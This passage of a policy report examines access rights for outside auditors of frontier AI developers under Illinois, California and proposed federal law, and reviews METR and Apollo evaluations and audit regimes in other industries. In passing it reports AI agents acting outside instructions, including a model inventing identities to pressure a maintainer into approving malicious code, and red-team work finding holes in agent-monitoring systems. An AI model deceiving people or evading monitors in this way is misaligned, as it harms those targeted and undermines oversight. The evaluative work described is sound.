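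The access clause gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations." These include unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act does not define "materials." An auditor might argue that it needs the model so it can rerun a biology test and confirm that the developer reported it honestly. The developer might reply that the test report is enough to audit compliance. The Act does not appoint anyone to settle such a disagreement during the audit.

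Interviews raise a similar problem. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. That would be hard to judge from documents alone, but the Act doesn't list staff among the sources an auditor may consult.

The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may limit copying and even note-taking, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act doesn't require these restrictions to be proportionate. If an auditor had to write a detailed assessment of a large company mostly from memory, the assessment would probably be worse.

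Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to put a short summary of the findings on its website, along with the report itself "with appropriate redactions." It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed "plus 5 years." The developer makes the redactions itself, without review by any official, and must describe their character and justification as far as secrecy allows.

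Under Illinois SB 315, state officials might see no more of a developer's audit report than the public does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists providing the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general among the developer's duties. The statute requires the developer to send them only the redacted copy, and the access they can request is also subject to redactions. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently thought they might obtain one, but the statute gives them no explicit right to it.

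The auditor's report must describe "the nature of the information reviewed," but it need not list what the developer refused to provide. An auditor could add a scope limitation, which is a formal statement that it lacked evidence it needed. The general auditing standards that the Act invokes might call for one. If a report has no such statement, readers still couldn't be sure that the auditor saw everything it asked for.

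Penalties are modest: a developer that fails to have an audit performed can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest developer required to have an audit, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act doesn't list refusing to give the auditor a document as a punishable failure, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the Act requires.

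The Act also punishes a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer must report how far such evaluators were involved with each new model, but the Act sets no minimum for either. For example, a developer could commit to a week of black-box testing, carry it out and receive a clean audit.

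The law firm Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The Act doesn't address whether auditors may see privileged documents. If auditors may not, a developer could keep some sensitive risk assessments out of the audit by having its lawyers commission them.

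### California, New York and Virginia

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, partly inspired the Illinois law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, as Cooley points out. In either state, an external evaluator still needs the developer's consent to access a model.

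In September 2026, California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The "new audit requirements" described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) apply to auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations," which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes an explicit provision that developers do not have to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary.

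AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits that assess compliance with state law, and the state can remove auditors that break its independence rules. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists many duties for auditors but no requirement that developers give them access.

SB 813 contains no access clause either, but the agency could still influence access. The bill's designation criteria are a minimum, and the agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation that fails to follow appropriate standards. The agency could decide that approving a model's safety on black-box evidence alone does not meet those standards. Developers would then have to provide more than black-box access to get an assessment from a designated body. They might want one because SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard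 relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit." Neither California nor Virginia has yet decided what its auditors will be entitled to see.

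### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees.

The bill's annual audit provision shares much of its wording with the one in Illinois, including the permission to restrict note-taking. But its access clause is broader and would give the auditor "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The word "personnel" resolves the doubt about interviews, and "systems" could plausibly include the model. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer would be less able to make its audit easy by promising little.

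A very large developer would also need a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, a developer that followed a weak one could pass the audit and fail the verifier's assessment.

Under the bill, verifiers would have stronger rights than auditors. They could request unredacted material, and the developer's security restrictions would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored." Verifiers' reports, due at least every six months, would have to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back an unwelcome one. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who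 opt in, could have a redaction reviewed if they thought it was too broad.

A developer that refused access would owe up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. Verifiers would also have reason to press for access. They could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

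The bill is still unclear about the access it requires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says verifiers would get access "at any time," but the text of the bill requires "timely access upon request." A developer close to a release might consider two weeks timely. The bill also does not mention activations, fine-tuning or versions of the model without safeguards. The Commerce Department could cover these in the minimum assessment requirements it would have to write within 180 days.

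The starting date is also uncertain, because the duty to retain a verifier begins one year after the department first licenses a verifier that can take on a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

The bill would stop states from imposing substantive rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As written, the bill would replace the Illinois access clause with a broader one. If Congress kept the ban on state rules but weakened the bill's access clause, auditors could get less access than Illinois has promised them.

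Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in September 2026 that the company supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before endorsed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Its support is stronger evidence that it accepts mandatory examination than that it accepts deep access. Earlier that year, its trade association, BSA, opposed giving the Commission employee-level access. A developer might also welcome a single federal audit because it would replace several state ones.

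### Newer proposals and the White House accord

Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September 2026. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Even without a detailed access clause, the power to block a release would give developers a reason to share evidence, because withholding it would risk delaying their products.

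California lawmakers want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill would make embedded evaluators, so far tried in voluntary pilots, a legal requirement. Its value would depend on what the auditors were allowed to access, since working on site does not guarantee the same permissions as employees.

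The nearest deadline, 31 December, is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and later agreed to hire external auditors by that date. They also agreed to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, found no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the contract gave the auditor very little access.

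The accord could still help researchers compare the access auditors get before and after audits become mandatory. Several signatories will probably have to undergo audits under Illinois law from 2028, so their voluntary audits in 2027 could serve as a baseline if they disclose what access they gave in both years.

### Where black-box access would be enough

The evaluator with the pathogen question might ask for a helpful-only version of the model and permission to fine-tune it. If the developer offers only an API key, it breaks no commitment under the accord's published deadlines, as long as it hires its auditor on time. SB 813 would not require the developer to offer even the API key.

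In Illinois, the same offer would break the law, because the auditor is entitled to documents (outside-the-box information). But a developer that handed over every relevant document and gave no access to the model might well comply. The auditor could then read the full results of the developer's biology tests and check that the developer ran the tests it had promised, but could not find out whether a better test would have revealed more.

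An EU signatory could offer black-box access if it was prepared to defend that as appropriate, though after release it would usually have to give some evaluators the less restricted version. It could not refuse if the Commission asked for more access under Article 92. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could insist that the helpful-only version was reasonably necessary, and it would have to report a refusal that materially limited its work. A company's ordinary auditor would have a weaker case for access, because it would check only whether the company had followed its framework.

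The penalty for refusing access also varies widely. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue refused access for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $600 million in the EU. In Illinois, it would be $1 million for a first violation, if a court agreed that the refusal was a violation. Regulators may impose much less. Even at the maximum, only the EU penalty would be large compared with what a frontier developer might lose if an evaluator found a serious flaw.

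In the illustrative model of the developer's choice, a company must pass an evaluation before it can sell. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act imposes that condition. The audits are annual and the verifiers' reports come at least twice a year, so a developer can release a model between them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but refusing access would not by itself prove such a risk. A developer that withheld access would face fines, and possibly a court order and an embarrassing report, but could keep selling the model in the meantime.

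## What have AI developers given evaluators so far?

In 2023, the leading AI developers gave evaluators access to a model for days or weeks. By late 2026, some were giving them desks, company computers and internal data, although no law required it. Developers have been slower to give up control over what evaluators publish. In one of the deepest assessments so far, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluator had found most informative.

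### Short tests and written assurances

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Evaluators in this period mostly prompted a model or ran it as an agent on a set of tasks, and they had little time. As late as autumn 2025, outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. METR, which did some of the earliest tests under the name ARC Evals, said that it had not audited anything and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight, although some people had taken it for an auditor.

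Access widened a little during 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The assessors included METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes. An evaluator with both versions can start work before the model is finished and then check whether the findings still hold for the launch candidate.

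For GPT-5, released in August 2025, outside teams tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. METR also received the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes before answering) and written assurances from OpenAI. An assurance can cover facts that prompting the model can't reveal, such as how the company trained it. Assurances are a weak form of outside-the-box information because the evaluator can't verify them, though a company that gives a false one has put a false statement on record.

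### Documents, interviews and internal models

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model covertly works against the people using it. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic also provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed how much Anthropic had redacted from it, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether any redaction affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report. Anthropic made five redactions. It labeled four as protecting intellectual property, and METR thought that label appropriate. That month METR also reported that one of its staff had spent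 three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said Anthropic's report did not adequately support it, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

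METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic, and Anthropic later gave it more access. This is modest evidence against the worry that an evaluator without legal rights has to be agreeable to keep its access. But METR had endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion, so its criticism put no product at risk. Nobody has yet seen how a developer treats an evaluator that concludes a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

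Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Because METR assessed the companies rather than any model due for release, it could examine systems that the public had never used. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

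### METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

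The access began the following month, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

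Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. It said it has to withhold information that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators are supposed to read this material and give the public reasoned conclusions about it. The commercial category could be very broad in practice. An evaluator studying whether a model can help make a pathogen may not need to mention computing power, but one studying how quickly the company is improving its models can hardly avoid it.

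The arrangement is also specific to METR. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR conducted a review under the older terms and published it five days after the announcement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is weak evidence of how Anthropic would use a veto, because the review contained less that the company might want to hide.

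The sharpest criticism came in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, when Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Gyges considered METR too close to Anthropic, since METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traced some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to donors who had invested in Anthropic. METR had only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access whenever it liked, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

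That last objection is the hardest to answer, since the right to publish does not entitle METR to stay. The objection about size is partly about money, and METR had announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's record on independence is mixed. Its May review shows that it will criticise Anthropic in public, but a member of the team that later assessed the company's research speed had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who did not have the conflict.

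### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. OpenAI said it would provide "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, based on what each evaluation needs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

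METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success). METR can sample checkpoints, read records from training and monitoring, and set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. In an earlier exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and found vulnerabilities.

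Apollo is examining four claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal such behaviour if it occurred. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected checkpoints, training records, flagged behaviour and access to researchers.

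Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This may be one of the first times that outside evaluators have had white-box access to a closed model. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says in an interview, such as that a test was badly run, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and describe how this limits its findings. OpenAI may also request delays in publication,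 according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is far easier to satisfy because it calls only for a partnership with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to something broader, which could still happen, since little time has passed since September.

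The arrangements made in 2026 differ both in access and in the developer's control over publication:

| Arrangement | Evaluator's access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, February to March | Best internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | Approves which non-public facts appear |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final and "railfree" versions with raw reasoning | Approves the post |
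| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Can redact any non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Internal risk report only | Can veto or redact; did neither |
| METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | No veto; can redact certain sensitive findings |
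| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, records and staff | Can request redactions and delay; must attest to what staff say |

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The assessment of research speed is the best test so far of what happens when a developer shows an evaluator a great deal. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI models. If it was, outsiders might have less time to notice and respond to new risks.

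METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not try the unreleased models itself and did not ask to. It therefore relied on records and interviews, and did almost no new testing of its own.

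METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

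METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

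Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. The reason is credible, because an accurate account of which methods sped up research would be useful to any competitor. It is also partly a safety argument, since Amodei had been urging the whole industry to slow down. But nobody outside Anthropic could overrule its redactions, whereas under the FRONTIER Act federal officials could review a redaction they thought too broad. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

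How much readers lost by not seeing all the evidence depends on which conclusion they care about. METR published the benchmark estimate, its confidence interval and the effect of different assumptions, and those numbers alone suggest a roughly twofold speed-up, with wide uncertainty. The unpublished evidence therefore seems to have changed the main estimate very little, though it may have made METR more confident in it.

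Readers have much less evidence about the causes of the acceleration and its future. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration was a subjective judgement, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence it used to weigh the rival explanations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The same limits apply to this finding, which is one of the hardest in the document to check and may be the most important for anyone deciding how urgently to regulate.

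The public did learn that Anthropic employees, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR called this very loose evidence, and how fast employees work is different from the pace at which the company produces better models. The estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear much more directly on that pace, are not public.

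Anthropic also narrowed the inquiry while it was under way by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, and it could not insist on the check because the arrangement was voluntary.

### A public estimate and a private one

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and the private version METR received. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading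 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two."

The exact wording comes from Brinsa, but METR's review supports the broader point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms that Anthropic shared a private version along with extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

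By leaving out the uncertainty in its estimate, Anthropic gave readers the impression that it was clearly below a line it may have crossed. The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic's best guess was 1.97, which is below 2. But the gap is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely.

An evaluator with black-box access could not have discovered this by prompting the models, because the evidence was in a document. The discovery also shows that redaction rights don't necessarily let a company hide everything awkward. But METR published its criticism on 5 November, about three months after the misleading sentence. In that time, a company improving its models at twice the old rate would have made about six months of progress at the old rate.

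### Did access grow through goodwill or pressure?

If developers share more when they are free to stop, compulsory evaluation could lead them to share less. But if they shared information because refusing had become damaging, a legal duty might put the same pressure on companies that have so far held back.

Several details fit the first explanation. Anthropic could turn down METR's requests, drop a line of inquiry and remove evidence from the final text. Those powers may be why it was comfortable letting METR see so much. A company that faced fines for withholding documents might hand over only what the law listed and have its lawyers handle every other request. The timing also fits, since METR interviewed Anthropic's staff for a review published in October 2025 and was testing its monitoring systems by March 2026, well before the run of incidents later that year.

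The autumn announcements look more like a response to pressure. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) linked Anthropic's announcement to incidents of AI agents acting outside their instructions, which had occurred every one or two weeks since late August. In one, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about another incident, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements both cited the White House accord, and Altman's pledge directly answered a rival's.

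Incidents can't be the whole explanation, because METR started its research-speed assessment on 12 August, before that run began. But that was three weeks after members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and ten days after the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Even the 2025 reviews followed the EU code of practice, in which both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised external testing. Whenever these companies have recently shared more with evaluators, they have also faced new or expected regulation.

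Pressure probably explains the change in publication terms better than it explains the growth in access. METR had been reading Anthropic's internal documents for a year before the company publicly committed not to veto METR's reports, and that commitment came during intense public attention. Both explanations can also be true, since a company may prefer to make generous concessions on its own terms while it can still influence the rules.

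That possibility makes it risky to predict a law's effect from these cases. A developer that opens up to evaluators in order to show that legislation is unnecessary, or to shape it, may lose that motive once the legislation passes. The access it gives them could then fall to the minimum the law sets. OpenAI may have shown how this could happen when it measured its November agreements against the accord rather than its chief executive's more ambitious promise. But this is weak evidence, because the accord is voluntary and the agreements are only a first phase.

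The companies involved are also unusual in having volunteered. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The list does not include SpaceX, which also signed the accord, or any Chinese developer. A legal duty would matter most for companies that have not volunteered, and the volunteers' experience gives little idea of how those companies would behave.

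Nobody has observed the same AI developer under both voluntary and mandatory evaluation, even among those that volunteered. METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 shows how much a willing developer can share while it keeps the right to refuse. To learn what happens when a developer loses that right, researchers have to look at industries where outside testing has been compulsory for decades.

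## What happened when other industries made outside testing compulsory?

Aircraft makers and some polluting factories have had to undergo outside testing for decades. Since 2023, the EU's largest online platforms and New York City employers that use hiring software have had to as well. In all four cases, the official findings sometimes lacked the most important evidence because some companies concealed it, others decided that the rule did not apply to them, and some auditors never collected it.

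### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to score or screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to compare results by sex and race, and must post a summary on its website. The audit's main figure is the "impact ratio." If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

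The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one. But a low published ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue the employer, and these audits have no privilege like the one that protects bank examinations. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a financial reason not to publish.

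For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the hiring software. This doesn't prove that the other 373 employers broke New York City's audit law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers only software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test. Two employers could use the same product and reach different answers, because the test depends on how much weight their recruiters give its scores. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is hiding an audit.

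Some employers withheld their audits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, mostly people who provide audits or related services. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and later removed it. It may have stopped using the software in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

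Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the software vendor that usually builds the tool and holds much of the data has no duty to help. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access to necessary data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another said some clients were "frugal" with data until the first results looked bad, and then gave full access, presumably hoping that more data would clear them.

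The rules gave auditors little support in these disputes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence it should collect. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the official guidance contains almost nothing about how to sample the data, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results.

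The published audits also had large gaps. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Many audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and the researchers calculated that tools could often have fallen below 0.8 if those applicants had been counted. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results unless somebody had saved a copy.

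In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's verdict that enforcement was "ineffective." The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits. An employer that withheld everything was harder to catch than one that published a flawed report, because the agency relied on complaints and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The agency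 has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much stronger position. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and Article 37 requires them to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer its questions. The auditor must then give an opinion of "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the platform met its obligations, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The report goes to the European Commission, which may take action against the platform. The platform, which chooses its own auditor, therefore benefits from a positive opinion.

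*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four audit reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper examined how the auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling children for advertising, and not using sensitive personal data to target advertisements.

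KPMG tried to check whether changing TikTok's settings had properly altered users' recommendations throughout the audit period. It reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. On a broader duty to protect minors, KPMG declined to reach a conclusion, known as a disclaimer of opinion, because the Commission already had open proceedings against TikTok.

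EY's reports contain fewer such admissions, but their evidence is not obviously better. EY stated that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults, but the public report gives no method or accuracy figure. For Facebook, EY accepted users' stated ages as meeting the legal standard of "reasonable certainty," so it did not have to test whether Meta could recognise a child who had lied. On sensitive data in Meta's advertising, EY pointed out who was contractually responsible for a campaign's data, which does not show what data the campaign used.

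Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that it could not verify something, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern holds, a platform does better with an auditor that accepts its statements than with one that asks for proof and reports not getting it. The evidence is thin, though. TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that KPMG audited, so the difference may reflect the habits of two accounting firms. The researchers also read only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential versions may describe methods that the public ones leave out.

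Platforms' own statements can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. For accounts that had never commented, TikTok explained 34% of videos by saying that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor that relied on those explanations would have misunderstood how the system worked.

None of this shows that TikTok refused to hand anything over. Recommender systems change constantly, and TikTok may have kept no record of how each earlier version behaved. An auditor with a right to all relevant data still can't get data that nobody kept. The same could happen with an AI developer that deletes old checkpoints or doesn't log what its models do during internal use.

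A specialist's findings can also fail to reach the published report. An accounting firm may hire a subcontractor for the technical work, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) questions whether the lead auditor would faithfully include a negative opinion from the subcontractor.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

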